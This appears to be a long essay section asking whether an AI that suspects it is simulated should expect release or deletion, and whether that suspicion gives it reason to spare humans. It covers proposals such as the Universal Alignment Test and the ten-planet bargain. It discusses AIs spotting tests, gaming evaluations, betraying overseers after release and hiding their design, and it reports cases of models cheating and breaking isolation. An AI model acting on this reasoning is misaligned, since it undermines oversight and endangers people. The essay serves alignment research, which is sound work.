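| Testing an AI | The simulators may need to limit its computing power to finish the test | The test is spoiled if the AI learns about it |

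Greene's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider also depends on what the simulators want, because he assumes that ending the simulation would kill everyone in it. That fear is reasonable if the simulators are indifferent to us. But if they ran the simulation to bring back the dead, letting the people in it disappear when it ended would defeat their purpose.

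## Should an AI built in a simulation expect release or deletion?

When a simulation ends, the simulators have to decide what to do with any AI that the people inside have built. They could delete it, keeping no running copy, or release it by giving it existence, resources or control in their own world. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation could estimate its chances of release by considering who might be running the simulation and why.

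### What could happen to it

The AI might never run. A superintelligence forecasting its rivals may stop the simulation as soon as it can infer what AI the humans are about to switch on. The AI would then exist only as a design, so it could not expect release or deletion.

Deletion is likely if an observer lets the AI run and records what it does. *The simulation hypothesis and the heaven clause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how routine the decision could be. In 2180 a Pentagon analyst copies a commercial simulation of the world to try out a military campaign. The run continues to 2190 to capture any delayed effects, then stops because continuing would waste money. The essay assumes that the analyst's own world already has superintelligences. If the simulated people built another in 2185, the analyst would have no use for it and some reason to fear it, because it might find a way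 to interfere with the computers it ran on. Builders would also delete AIs that failed their test.

Simulators might instead store the AI without running it. A historian could archive a run in case new questions come up, and a builder could keep failed designs to find out why they failed. A stored AI experiences nothing, so storage is better for it than deletion only if someone may run it again.

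Some simulators would let the AI continue inside the simulation. Entertainers might keep a world going as long as it had an audience, and a superintelligence could be its most interesting character. Simulators who bring back the dead might keep an AI that the revived people relied on. A commenter on *Our Reality* suggests that humans could prolong a forecasting run by pausing AI development, since the simulator would have to wait for its result. An AI might try something similar by leaving its own plans undecided, but a simulator with a trillion other runs could abandon this one.

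Simulators who like the AI but don't trust it with much might give it a small reward outside the simulation. To thank it or keep a promise, they might copy it onto a computer of its own in their world. Other simulators might release an AI for commercial reasons. If the simulation is a trial for a video game, the AI that makes the best opponent might end up on millions of players' computers. Tallinn's superintelligences, which talk by simulating one another, might keep the partners they enjoyed talking to.

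Only a builder has much reason to offer an AI control outside the simulation, by handing over its own world to an AI that had treated its makers well. But the builder might install the AI's design and delete the individual AI that passed the test. An AI that wanted to go on living would gain nothing from this, while one that only wanted AIs like itself to be in charge would get what it wanted.

### The Universal Alignment Test

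Green and colleagues, working with a pseudonymous researcher called plex, developed an AI goal around this last possibility. Their unfinished proposal, the Universal Alignment Test, relies on "aligning simulators". These are builders who have not fully solved alignment and would give control of their own universe to a design that treated its creators well.

Humans would then build an AI that wants only for an agent with similar goals to control the world one level up. To get this, it has to be an AI that simulators trying to align an AI would choose. These simulators want an AI that will serve its creators, so it should serve the people who appear to have created it.

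The idea is related to anthropic capture, which the EA Forum defines as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and therefore tries to please its simulators. But pleasing them directly would fail this test. Suppose the simulators love silence, and the AI guesses this correctly and makes the whole Earth quiet, ignoring the wishes of the humans who built it. The simulators have seen it neglect its creators to serve somebody it imagined above them. If they built it in their world, it would probably neglect them too and try to please whoever it imagined was simulating them. Acting on a correct guess about their wishes is therefore as damaging as acting on a wrong one, and the argument holds even if the simulators share no human values.

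The simulators might notice that the AI serves humans only to win control of the next world. Green and colleagues reply that, once installed in the simulators' world, the AI would serve the simulators for the same reason, to win control of the world above theirs. It would do so even if it was almost certain that no higher world existed, because outcomes without a higher world don't count toward its goal.

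This could become unstable over time. As a civilisation spreads across galaxies, fewer possible simulators could have computers large enough to simulate it, and the AI would be acting for the benefit of an increasingly strange group of them. Green and colleagues suggest that the AI could avoid this by committing itself early, or by building a successor that simply cares about humans and then shutting itself down. Simulators who saw this might expect an AI of the same design to do the same for them.

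The simulated humans would also need the AI to leave their world running after its promotion. Green and colleagues think it would have a reason to do so, because keeping that world running would help reassure its new creators that it would not switch off theirs when it moved up again.

### Offers from hostile simulators

The main difficulty is that other simulators could offer release for the opposite conduct. In an earlier version of the proposal, the AI wanted only to exist in the world that was simulating it. A hostile superintelligence that wanted paperclips could exploit this by committing to run the AI in its own world if and only if the AI immediately built a paperclip maximizer in ours.

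The offer would require very little of the hostile superintelligence, which only has to run one more program. In return, it could gain every unsimulated world in which the same AI thought of the offer and accepted it. This is a form of acausal trade, so the two don't have to exchange messages. Green and colleagues add that hostile superintelligences may far outnumber aligning simulators, and that each could make many such offers.

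Some of these offers would conflict. A paperclip minimizer would offer the AI release for destroying paperclips, while another AI would want staples. If no offer stood out, the AI might ignore them all and stay loyal to humans. Green and colleagues find this plausible but did not want to rely on it, so they changed the AI's goal to full control of a universe at least as big as ours appears to be. To satisfy that goal, a hostile superintelligence would have to give up its own universe rather than just a small computer.

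Surrendering a universe may still be worthwhile for a hostile superintelligence. If doing so persuaded the AIs in ten unsimulated worlds to make paperclips, it would gain ten universes for the one it gave up. But if 100 rivals were competing for the same AIs, it would have to consider that it might surrender a universe and get nothing. Green and colleagues say they are less certain of the repair than they would like, partly because it depends on how a hostile superintelligence would weigh these possibilities. They also don't know how much weight to give different universes in the calculation.

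The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that if the design really does serve whoever builds it, a superintelligence that wants paperclips can give the AI control of a universe and lose nothing, because the AI will go on making paperclips there. But the AI has just accepted an offer from its simulators to betray the people who built it. Once in control, it would probably accept the next offer too, from simulators who are unlikely to want paperclips. This gives the hostile superintelligence good reason not to hand over its universe, and aligning simulators would reject an AI that guessed at their wishes for the same reason.

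Simulators who are trying to align an AI have a reason to keep a promise to release it, because they want an aligned AI. A hostile superintelligence already has what it wants by the time it has to keep the promise, so it only loses by releasing the AI. The AI would have to be confident that the superintelligence would keep its promise anyway, which is harder to believe when the promised reward is a whole universe.

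Offers that aren't hostile could also reward bad conduct. The video game company might want a convincing villain. One participant in the discussion of *Our Reality* imagines simulators who test whether simulated minds can work out where they are and hack their way out. An AI that stayed quietly loyal to its makers would meet neither standard.

The proposal also has more basic gaps. Nobody has supplied the exact mathematical definitions it needs of "one level up" and "control over resources", and nobody knows how to give a neural network a precisely specified goal. The second gap was the main reason another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, thought the approach probably wouldn't work. The document still lists a bribery problem to fix, and recommends working on a different alignment proposal that seems easier to implement and "somewhat less doomy". Plex wrote to the group that there were "so many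 ways this could go wrong", but that it was probably still worth trying.

### The chance of release

As a made-up example, suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is not in a simulation, a 45% chance that observers are simulating it and will delete it when they finish, and a 5% chance that builders are testing it and will release it if it passes.

Even if the AI is certain to pass, it has only a 5% chance of release. It has a 45% chance of deletion whatever it does, because observers who have finished with it don't care whether it was kind. Deletion is therefore at least nine times as likely as release. If the AI has only an 80% chance of passing, and builders release only half of the AIs that pass, its chance of release falls to 2%.

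| Not simulated | Simulated by observers | Tested by builders | Release, if it is certain to pass | Deletion whatever it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 81% |

As the AI becomes more confident that it is in a simulation, its chances of release and deletion both rise, as a comparison of the first row with the last two shows. To expect release rather than deletion, it needs a reason to think that builders are more common than observers. The number of runs each group would make is evidence against this. If there were a million builders' runs for every trillion observers' runs that included a working AI, and the AI thought it had a 50% chance of being in one of these runs, its chance of release would be at most about one in two million.

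But the AI knows that it is running, which its makers could not know beforehand. The more often forecasters stop their simulations before that point, the less likely a running AI is to be in one. Suppose the engineers about to switch the AI on estimated 50%, 45% and 5%, and 40 of the observers' 45 percentage points belonged to forecasters who stop before then. Once the AI is running, it can rule those forecasters out. If every other possible world gets as far as running the AI, the remaining possibilities are 50, 5 and 5 out of 60. The AI should now think there is an 83% chance that it is unsimulated and about an 8% chance of each kind of simulator, so release has become as likely as deletion.

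The post *A Neglected Alignment Strategy* includes a more optimistic table of what an AI gains by cooperating with humans or turning against them. In a simulation, a cooperating AI passes the test and continues to exist, while a hostile one is found out and terminated. The table treats every simulation as a test. With the weights in the first row above, a simulated AI that cooperates perfectly still has a 90% chance of deletion. Observers would delete a hostile AI too, so they don't give it a reason to turn against humans, but they make cooperation a much less reliable way to survive.

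An AI with the Universal Alignment Test's goal would use the same numbers differently. It can't win control of a higher world if there isn't one, or if the simulators only want to watch, so it would base its conduct on the builders' 5% alone. Its chance of success would still be no more than 5%. For the humans, the outcome depends on how that 5% divides. If four of the five percentage points belonged to simulators who reward loyalty and one to simulators who reward betrayal, the AI would be loyal. With an equal split, it would have no reason to prefer either. Green and colleagues accept that simulators who reward loyalty can be very rare overall, as long as they make up a large enough share of those who might hand over control.

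### Could builders trust a pass?

Builders learn most from an AI that doesn't know it is being tested, and *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* treats it as crucial that the AI believes nobody outside is watching or judging it. If half of all designs are loyal and the test catches 95% of the disloyal ones, about 95% of those that pass are loyal. But if the disloyal AIs suspect a test and nine in ten of them behave well because of it, only about 53% of those that pass are loyal, so the builders learn almost nothing from the test.

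Current AIs do sometimes notice. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites an evaluation of GPT-5 by the research organisation METR. The model sometimes reasoned about the fact that it was being tested, and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. The supplement also describes how a more capable AI could distinguish the real world from a laboratory's simulation:

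- The real world is detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs.
- Its laws are simple and apply everywhere, unlike those of a video game with an AI added to it.
- If the AI makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent humans may follow within a day, and those are much harder to fake than a billion stupid ones.

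These signs would help an AI recognise a test designed by a company today. They would be much less useful if the simulators had computed an entire human world, because simulated engineers would really have built the AI, the same laws would apply everywhere, and the traders would have minds. The AI could still suspect a test because it had read Bostrom, but it could not confirm the suspicion by looking for crudely simulated details, unless the builders had saved computing power somewhere the AI could notice.

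An AI that behaves well because it suspects it is in a simulation may be safe only while the suspicion lasts. It is like a person who is a good neighbour because the police might be watching. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) argues that supervision produces only this conditional compliance, and that a superintelligent system will eventually defect when that serves its goals better. Suppose an AI could gain 1 unit of whatever it wants by betraying its makers, or 100 units from simulators who release it for being loyal. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that such simulators exist, loyalty has an expected value of 5 units, so it behaves. If it is released and thinks there is only a 0.5% chance of another set of simulators above its new world, loyalty is worth half a unit, and it has a reason to betray the simulators who released it. The temptation would probably grow as well, because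 it would now have their whole world within reach.

Builders could check for this by faking the release. They would tell the AI it had passed, wake it in a simulated copy of their own world, and see how it treated simulated versions of them. Some AI researchers have suggested a similar plan, discussed in the supplement, in which an AI moves through a series of larger and larger simulations until it can no longer be sure that any world is real. According to the supplement, this would probably fail because the real world would be the first one that explained where the AI came from. That objection is weaker here because an AI that began in a world like ours has already lived in one that seemed to explain its origins. After one false release, it might never fully believe in a true one, which would help the builders.

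One of two other checks Cannell proposes in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* is whether an AI will help others even when this does it great harm. The check stands in for whether a powerful AI would put human survival above its own. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation could pass too easily, because if it expects the simulators to revive and reward it, it can give up its simulated life for its own benefit.

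The other check is to ask the people the AI affected. At the final moment, the builders would copy the other inhabitants, including the dead, out of the simulation and let each of them inspect the possible worlds and choose which to live in next. Cannell expects this to take little computation compared with running the simulation, and thinks it could help show how faithfully the winning AI had served the others. An AI that had looked benevolent from outside while making everyone miserable would do badly. But the choices would reflect only how the AI behaved, so the builders couldn't use them to distinguish a loyal AI from one that behaved well because it expected the vote.

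Builders who want to install the design rather than the individual AI have a further problem, because the AI that passed learned from the simulated people's internet, and a new AI in the simulators' world would learn from different records. Green and colleagues raise this problem but don't solve it. They also point out that the AI might try to hide how its design works, in case the simulators used that knowledge to build a different AI. Hiding it would make it harder for the simulators to check that the AI was trustworthy, so a cautious builder would probably reject an AI that did this.

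### Would simulators owe it continued existence?

If the AI is conscious, deleting it might be wrong even after it has served its purpose. It is harder to judge whether the AI would be conscious than whether simulated humans would be. Bostrom assumes that copying a brain's processing would produce consciousness, but we can infer little from that about a machine with a different design.

In *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator who thinks it is enough to give simulated beings lives worth living. By that standard, simulators could delete an AI that had enjoyed its existence. But parents who give a child ten happy years don't gain the right to then end its life. They couldn't excuse doing so by saying that they would never have had the child if they had expected to look after it for longer, and it is not obvious why simulators could use that excuse.

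*The simulation hypothesis and the heaven clause* proposes that people who run simulations should provide "aftercare", a peaceful existence somewhere else for simulated people who are no longer useful. It appeals to the Golden Rule and suggests that companies might agree because aftercare would be good publicity. The essay is about simulated humans, but the Golden Rule would apply to any conscious being the simulators have made.

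Releasing a superintelligence would be much more dangerous than releasing a simulated human. Simulators could reasonably refuse to release one that had killed its makers, but they wouldn't have to delete it, just as a country can imprison a murderer without executing him. They could keep it running in a sealed simulation, slowly if it needed a lot of computing power, or store it until they knew how to revive it safely. Builders may have a stronger duty to such an AI than observers do, because they chose its design as an experiment and deliberately gave it the chance to do wrong. If 100,000 histories each produced one AI and only 100 were trustworthy, builders would have 99,900 others to look after, and storing them all would be far easier than giving each a pleasant life.

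It is also unclear what would count as a pleasant life. An AI that wants paperclips may value its own survival only as a way to get more of them, and might not benefit from a comfortable retirement. The simulators could surround it with simulated paperclips, but that would be deception if it wanted real ones. Deletion might be bad for such an AI mainly because it prevents the AI from achieving its goal, and the simulators have no duty to let it do that.

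These duties affect what the AI should expect only if its simulators recognise them. If one observer in ten kept every AI it had finished with, the 45% chance of deletion in the first example would fall to 40.5%, with a 4.5% chance of storage or continued life. However, simulators who took these duties seriously might also create fewer conscious AIs, so a larger share of the conscious AIs that did exist would have simulators willing to delete them.

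## Does the chance of being in a simulation give an AI a reason to treat humans well?

Even a slim hope of a reward from simulators could give a powerful AI a reason to spare the humans around it, because sparing them might take almost none of its resources. Suppose it wants to surround the Sun with solar panels and use all the light. To keep the Earth habitable, it has to leave a gap for the sunlight that would otherwise reach us. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that the AI would lose 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light through the gap, or about one part in two billion. *Alignment by default*, a short online post, replies that the AI would probably think it had a much greater chance than that of being in a test of its willingness to spare its creators.

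That comparison leaves out what other simulators might do. Observers who would delete the AI whatever it did shouldn't affect its decision, so only simulators who would treat it differently depending on its conduct matter. Let b be the probability that the AI is in base reality, k the probability that its simulators reward it for sparing humans, and h the probability that they reward it for harming them. If sparing humans costs C in base reality, and both kinds of simulator would pay a reward of R, the AI does better by sparing them when

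**(k − h) × R > b × C**

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in base reality, a 49% chance that its simulators don't care what it does, a 0.6% chance that they reward kindness, and a 0.4% chance that they reward harm. If the reward is worth as much as the AI's whole income, the left side of the formula is about nine million times the right side, so the AI should spare humans. If the 0.6% and 0.4% are swapped, it should harm them, by nearly the same margin. Because sparing humans would take so little of the AI's income, the decision depends almost entirely on which kind of simulator is more likely.

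The size of the reward matters too. If the simulators' reward were only a billionth of the AI's income, the AI in the first case would do better to take the sunlight.

### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that humans could make kind simulators more likely by promising to become them. He imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that is about to turn the Earth into computers so it can carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places. Under his proposal, humans would publicly promise that if they built a friendly AI that year instead, they would later have it simulate the rogue AI, with the same goals and observations, up to the moment it decided whether to destroy humanity. They would switch off the simulated AI before it finished its calculation if it tried to do so, and let it finish if it relented.

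A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it wasn't the simulated one. Suppose destroying the Earth would raise its chance of finishing the calculation from 99% to 99.9%, but it sees a 1% chance that it is in Nelson's simulation. If it attacks, it can succeed only if it is real, so its overall chance is 98.9%, slightly lower than the 99% it would have if it left humanity alone.

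The example works well because the AI wants only the answer to a calculation. It can get that answer in a simulation, and once it has it, it has no use for a second galaxy. Bostrom's account of anthropic capture, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), also depends on the AI having modest aims. According to *A testable framework for AI alignment*, he had in mind an AI with easily satisfied goals that thinks it may well be simulated and tries to please its simulators. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares this belief to an off-switch that the AI can't stop anyone from pressing.

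Nelson noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar case about a human in 2004. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, though Elga isn't entirely comfortable with the conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender.

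An AI might not give in either. Nelson's list of ways his plan could fail, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), includes an AI that sees the plan as coercion and has a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. An AI could even rewrite itself, before hearing any such threats, so that it couldn't understand them. Simulators would then gain nothing by punishing it. But if they switched it off anyway, it would lose the chance to do its calculation in every simulation, so rewriting itself helps only if it expects them to give up on punishing it.

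Nelson also worried about choosing the wrong promise, so he drafted an "Open Promise". Humans who survived would ask a superintelligence which promise they should have made, and then keep it. Keeping it could take no more than 0.001% of their resources, and nobody would have to do anything they considered blatantly unethical. The promise also had to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same proportion, for instance by lowering the chance of destruction from 50% to 49.9995%.

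### Ten planets for one

A later version of the bargain offers the AI a reward instead of threatening it. If humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe, they use some of their resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the humans watch what it does.

The AI earns the reward by preventing anyone from building a dangerous rival, leaving the humans otherwise free, and rewriting itself so that it can't harm them for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own world. If it harms the humans, or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before rewriting itself, it gets at most a computer to run on. Even then, it may be better off than if nobody had simulated it, which makes the plan less like blackmail.

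A real AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would give up one planet, the Earth, by accepting these terms. The table shows how it fares on average if it considers only two possibilities, being in base reality and being in one of these simulations.

| Chance of being in such a simulation | Planets gained | Planets lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| 9.1% (one in eleven) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
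| 50% | 5 | 0.5 | +4.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 | +8.9 |

The humans can raise the first figure by running more simulations. Suppose only 1% of civilisations solve alignment, and each of those runs 1,000 simulations of an AI takeover. Every 100 civilisations then produce 99 real takeovers and 1,000 simulated ones, so an AI that has just taken over has a 91% chance of being in a simulation.

For the paperclip AI, one simulation with a prize of 10,000 planets would work just as well. The AI's chance of being simulated would fall to 1%, but the expected gain would still be about 100 times the expected loss. The number of simulations matters more to an AI that mainly wants to survive, because a larger prize would do little to make up for a lower chance of being simulated.

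The plan has separate terms for that kind of AI. In a simulation, it is guaranteed survival if it hands power to a successor aligned with humans, a 50% chance if it only leaves humans alone, and at most a 25% chance if it harms them. Suppose such an AI thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and would certainly survive if real. Its overall chance of survival is then at most 62.5% if it harms humans and 75% if it leaves them alone. Handing over power could bring that chance close to 100%, provided the successor protects the AI.

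Humans get much less from the paperclip AI than they would from an aligned one. They keep the Earth but lose the rest of the universe, and many may die before the bargain takes effect. Under the plan, the more people the AI kills, the smaller its reward, but an AI fighting for control has far more than ten planets at stake. The smaller reward wouldn't stop it from using nuclear weapons if they improved its chance of winning billions of galaxies by even one in a million.

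### Would anyone be left to pay?

Nobody will keep the promise unless humans, or a civilisation enough like them, solve alignment somewhere. A critic of the plan argues that success could be much less likely than people's uncertainty suggests. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance because they don't know how hard alignment is. But if it is actually very hard, almost every version of our history branching off from now ends badly, and the few survivors would have to spread their resources over too many failures. If success needs 75 lucky coin flips in a row, there are about 4 × 10^22 failures for each success. Even if the survivors gave up everything they owned, they could hardly get back one star for each lost world.

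But the simulators could come from a version of humanity that split from ours 200 years ago rather than last year, or from another species that once had the same fear. If one civilisation in 100 succeeds, it has to cover the 99 that fail. At ten planets for one, that takes 990 planets, which a civilisation with whole galaxies could easily spare.

However, the AI may lose more than a planet by sparing the Earth. Turning the whole Earth into a factory might be the quickest way to launch spacecraft, and any delay puts more galaxies out of reach as space expands. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe is lost this way each year. If rival aliens are also expanding, a year's delay might lose the AI as much as one part in 100 million. With one success for every 99 failures, the successful civilisation would have to give up about a millionth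 of its resources to match that loss. If fewer than one in 100 million succeeded, they couldn't match it even by giving up everything. The AI could avoid some of the delay by building its factories on Mars, or by using the time to check its plans.

People may also be unwilling to keep the promise. Those who fear for their families today would gladly promise ten distant planets to save them. A million years later, they or their descendants will be safe, and may prefer to fill all ten planets with happy people. Nelson's 2012 list included this "credibility gap", along with the possibility that people would keep a vague promise in some trivial way. One sceptic compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, but the child might be more likely to keep a vow to spend only one hundred-millionth of it.

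The AI doesn't need certainty, though. If only half of the successful civilisations in the earlier example ran their 1,000 simulations, its chance of being in one would fall from 91% to 83%. Not everyone would need to support the promise, as long as its supporters controlled some of the resources.

The survivors might also have moral reasons to refuse. Simulating a takeover could mean creating billions of people in order to frighten or kill some of them. Under the plan, the simulators would use actors or people without feelings where possible, and otherwise give the victims an afterlife good enough that they would be glad to have existed. Some AIs might have goals that nobody should satisfy, such as tormenting animals. The simulators could offer such an AI a substitute, but it might not accept one, and it would then have no reason to spare anyone.

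### Could other simulators want the opposite?

In the discussion of *Alignment by default*, a critic argues that an AI knows nothing about the world outside or why anyone simulated it. The simulators might be testing whether it spares its creators, but they might also be testing whether it can design the best solar shell, pursue its own goals efficiently or wipe out humanity. Human survival is a very specific outcome, so the critic sees no reason to expect more simulators to reward it than to reward something incompatible with it. The post's author concedes that the other possibilities combined may well be more likely than a test of kindness, but doubts that many simulators would want humans dead for its own sake.

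The distinction matters because most of these other tests would hardly penalise kindness. A simulator who wanted an efficient solar shell might mark the AI down by one part in two billion for leaving a gap. Suppose the AI sees a 10% chance of such a test and a 1% chance of a test of kindness, with the same maximum reward. Sparing humans raises its expected reward by 1% of that maximum if kindness is tested, and the possible efficiency test lowers it by less than a ten-billionth. The AI should therefore leave the gap, even though the efficiency test is ten times as likely.

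This changes if only the most efficient of many designs gets a reward, because even the smallest shortfall could then lose the whole reward. It also changes if hostile simulators offer release in return for betrayal, as Green and colleagues feared when they designed the Universal Alignment Test. The incentives for and against kindness cancel only if they are almost exactly equal, but an AI that can't estimate either has no firm reason to be kind.

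Advocates of the ten-planet bargain think humans would offer more to save the Earth than an AI that wants paperclips would offer to have it destroyed, because humans value the Earth for the people on it. Descendants of humans who survived would have an obvious reason to simulate the years before AI and to care what happened to the people in them. The paperclip AI would gain only one planet for each real world in which another such AI destroyed the Earth, so it would have little reason to offer ten planets to encourage that destruction.

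Nelson pointed out in 2007 that an AI that wants to survive might instead take over the world and then create many simulated copies of its younger self. If it let all of them live, a young AI would have reason to think that its simulator was probably its own older self, who wouldn't mind if the young AI killed everyone. Humans could respond by running more simulations, but the AI might have a larger share of the universe's resources than they do to use for its copies.

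Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are not persuaded by any of these ideas. In the online supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a superintelligence would have no particular reason to think its simulators favoured AIs that treated humans well. If it took remote possibilities seriously, it would also have to consider the possibility of an alien who would be very upset if it didn't kill the humans. It would weigh these speculations against the resources humans control on Earth, which would be especially useful at the start of its expansion.

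They say the same about older superintelligences among the stars. These superintelligences would deal with one another for benefits they could verify, so if a new one killed humans, they wouldn't take that as proof that it breaks its agreements. Humans aren't clever enough to be parties to such agreements.

The ten-planet bargain is partly meant to supply the missing reason. If an AI reads that some humans intend to reward kindness, it has evidence that people in a more successful history might do so. That is better than a guess about an unknown alien. But it is only weak evidence of what those people would do after they succeeded, and it doesn't show how often they succeed.

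### What if the AI decides that its world is real?

The bargain can appeal even to an AI that cares only about base reality and regards simulated paperclips as worthless, because the simulators would provide the ten planets in their own world. The bargain fails with an AI whose goal refers only to the world around it. For example, an AI that wants to fill the particular universe it is in with paperclips gains nothing from planets in another one.

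The signs that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would give the AI little help in concluding that its world isn't simulated, because the simulators in this bargain would have the resources of many galaxies and could even use real planets under artificial skies. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that a superintelligence might wonder about simulators on that scale, and disputes only that the AI would expect those simulators to care about us.

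Even without a decisive sign, an AI that sees no intervention for a long time may gradually stop believing in simulators, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* points out. Suppose an AI puts the chance that it is in a ten-planet simulation at 10%, and thinks such simulators would have a 50% chance of revealing themselves within a year. If they haven't done so after a year, the chance that it is in such a simulation falls to about 5%, below the one in eleven (about 9%) at which the bargain breaks even.

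For this reason, the bargain requires the AI to rewrite itself early, while it still can't tell whether it is in a simulation. *Alignment by default* adds that simulators couldn't trust an AI that was willing to lower its estimate of the chance that it was in a simulation, because it would find evidence of being in the real world as soon as they released it. But a lasting commitment is difficult to make, because the AI would have to ensure that its much more intelligent successors kept the commitment, which is a version of the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve.

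An AI might never take the chance of being in a simulation seriously enough to change its behaviour. Nelson observed in a 2012 list that humans don't change their behaviour in response to simulation arguments, and suggested that the reasons may also apply to other powerful minds. An AI could also act before thinking about simulations at all.

Present models that suspect a test may behave better, or they may try to beat the test. *A testable framework for AI alignment* reviews the research. In stress tests of 16 models, published in 2025, the researchers told Claude to assess whether it was in a test before it acted. It misbehaved less when it said that it was in a test and more when it said that the situation was real. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research the same year, awareness of being evaluated reduced covert rule-breaking. But in 2026, OpenAI agents in cybersecurity evaluations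 broke out of their isolation and attacked outside systems, largely to cheat on their tasks. An investigation of their messages found that some joined in although they recognised that the activity was unethical. None of these models had to decide whether its whole world was simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would weigh that possibility.

### Telling the AI what the simulation is for

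Whether simulators would reward kindness depends on what they want. *A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes giving AIs an answer through an invented worldview called Simulation Theology. The worldview is modeled on robot training, in which engineers use the experience of thousands of simulated robots to improve a single network that later controls a real machine. Humans take the place of the simulated robots in this worldview. A being in base reality runs our universe to train a network on human lives, and will eventually use that network in its own world.

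An AI that believed this would have three connected reasons to protect humans: they are the reason the simulation exists, the AI will cease to exist if the simulation stops being useful, and the simulator sees everything the AI does. The simulator may tolerate some harm to people, but the AI can't tell how much. The AI also has a reason not to manipulate people or make them all alike, because forced or repetitive lives would provide poor training. The paper argues that the AI can't replace humans as a source of training, and that the simulator would have no reason to take the AI out of the simulation afterwards.

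This differs from the ten-planet bargain because the AI has nothing to gain outside the simulation. It protects humans to keep its world running. It may therefore have a motive to prolong their training indefinitely, since the simulation would also end if the training succeeded.

The paper presents its worldview as a hypothesis to test on AIs and does not claim that it is true. It requires the worldview to be consistent with what is known about reality, but many stories about simulators would meet that requirement. A superintelligence could accept that its simulators might be training humans and still think the simulators were more likely to be forecasting rivals or playing a game. The paper acknowledges that the AIs with the worst goals may be the least receptive, or may only pretend to believe. It proposes experiments to test whether the three reasons work better together than separately.

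### What might an AI owe to more powerful beings?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers a wider group of beings whom an AI might have reason to respect. The cosmic host is his name for whoever has the dominant influence at the largest scale of existence. It could consist of simulators, advanced civilisations in distant parts of the universe, superintelligences, God or some mixture of these. He thinks it probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could.

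The members of the host might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions, perhaps because advanced societies come to want similar things or because they cooperate by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom thinks that if such norms exist, we have prudential reasons to respect them, because the host may be able to affect our interests. He also gives moral reasons. A traveller sharing a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked him to, even if he is strong enough to shut it, and a guest should follow the rules of the house, even odd ones. Beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about moral truths, if there are any to discover.

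He concludes from this that AI makers should try to build a superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen". It would cooperate widely, respect the host's preferences, and help settle conflicts among the host's members when it could do so without making them worse. It might be free to use some of its resources for its own purposes, but neither it nor its makers should decide for themselves how much weight their interests deserve and insist on getting it.

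The makers should also show the host some humility. Bostrom suggests that the host may care about how the makers reach decisions as well as what they build, and that a hard maximising attitude might be wrong. An AI that spared humans only because the expected reward exceeded the value of the sunlight might not make a good impression on the host.

The chance of being in a simulation doesn't guarantee that an AI will treat humans well. The host might care about the welfare of people in places it doesn't control, and if so, a good cosmic citizen would protect them. But Bostrom warns that an exclusive focus on humans and other earthly beings may be "objectionable and unwise". He thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make us much less likely to ever build it. It might prefer us to solve alignment first, as long as the aligned AI was cooperative. Most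 people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100, so human values are fairly easy to satisfy. An AI that shared those values would be easier to live with than one that always wanted more.

It is also hard to obey norms that nobody has communicated. Bostrom suggests imagining how a disinterested observer would see a question, and keeping resources available until we know more. His examples support deferring to a host about windows and house rules, but they don't show that a guest should hurt another guest because the host wants it. An AI that harmed its makers because of a guess about what the host wants would risk acting wrongly, and it would fail any test of its loyalty to them.
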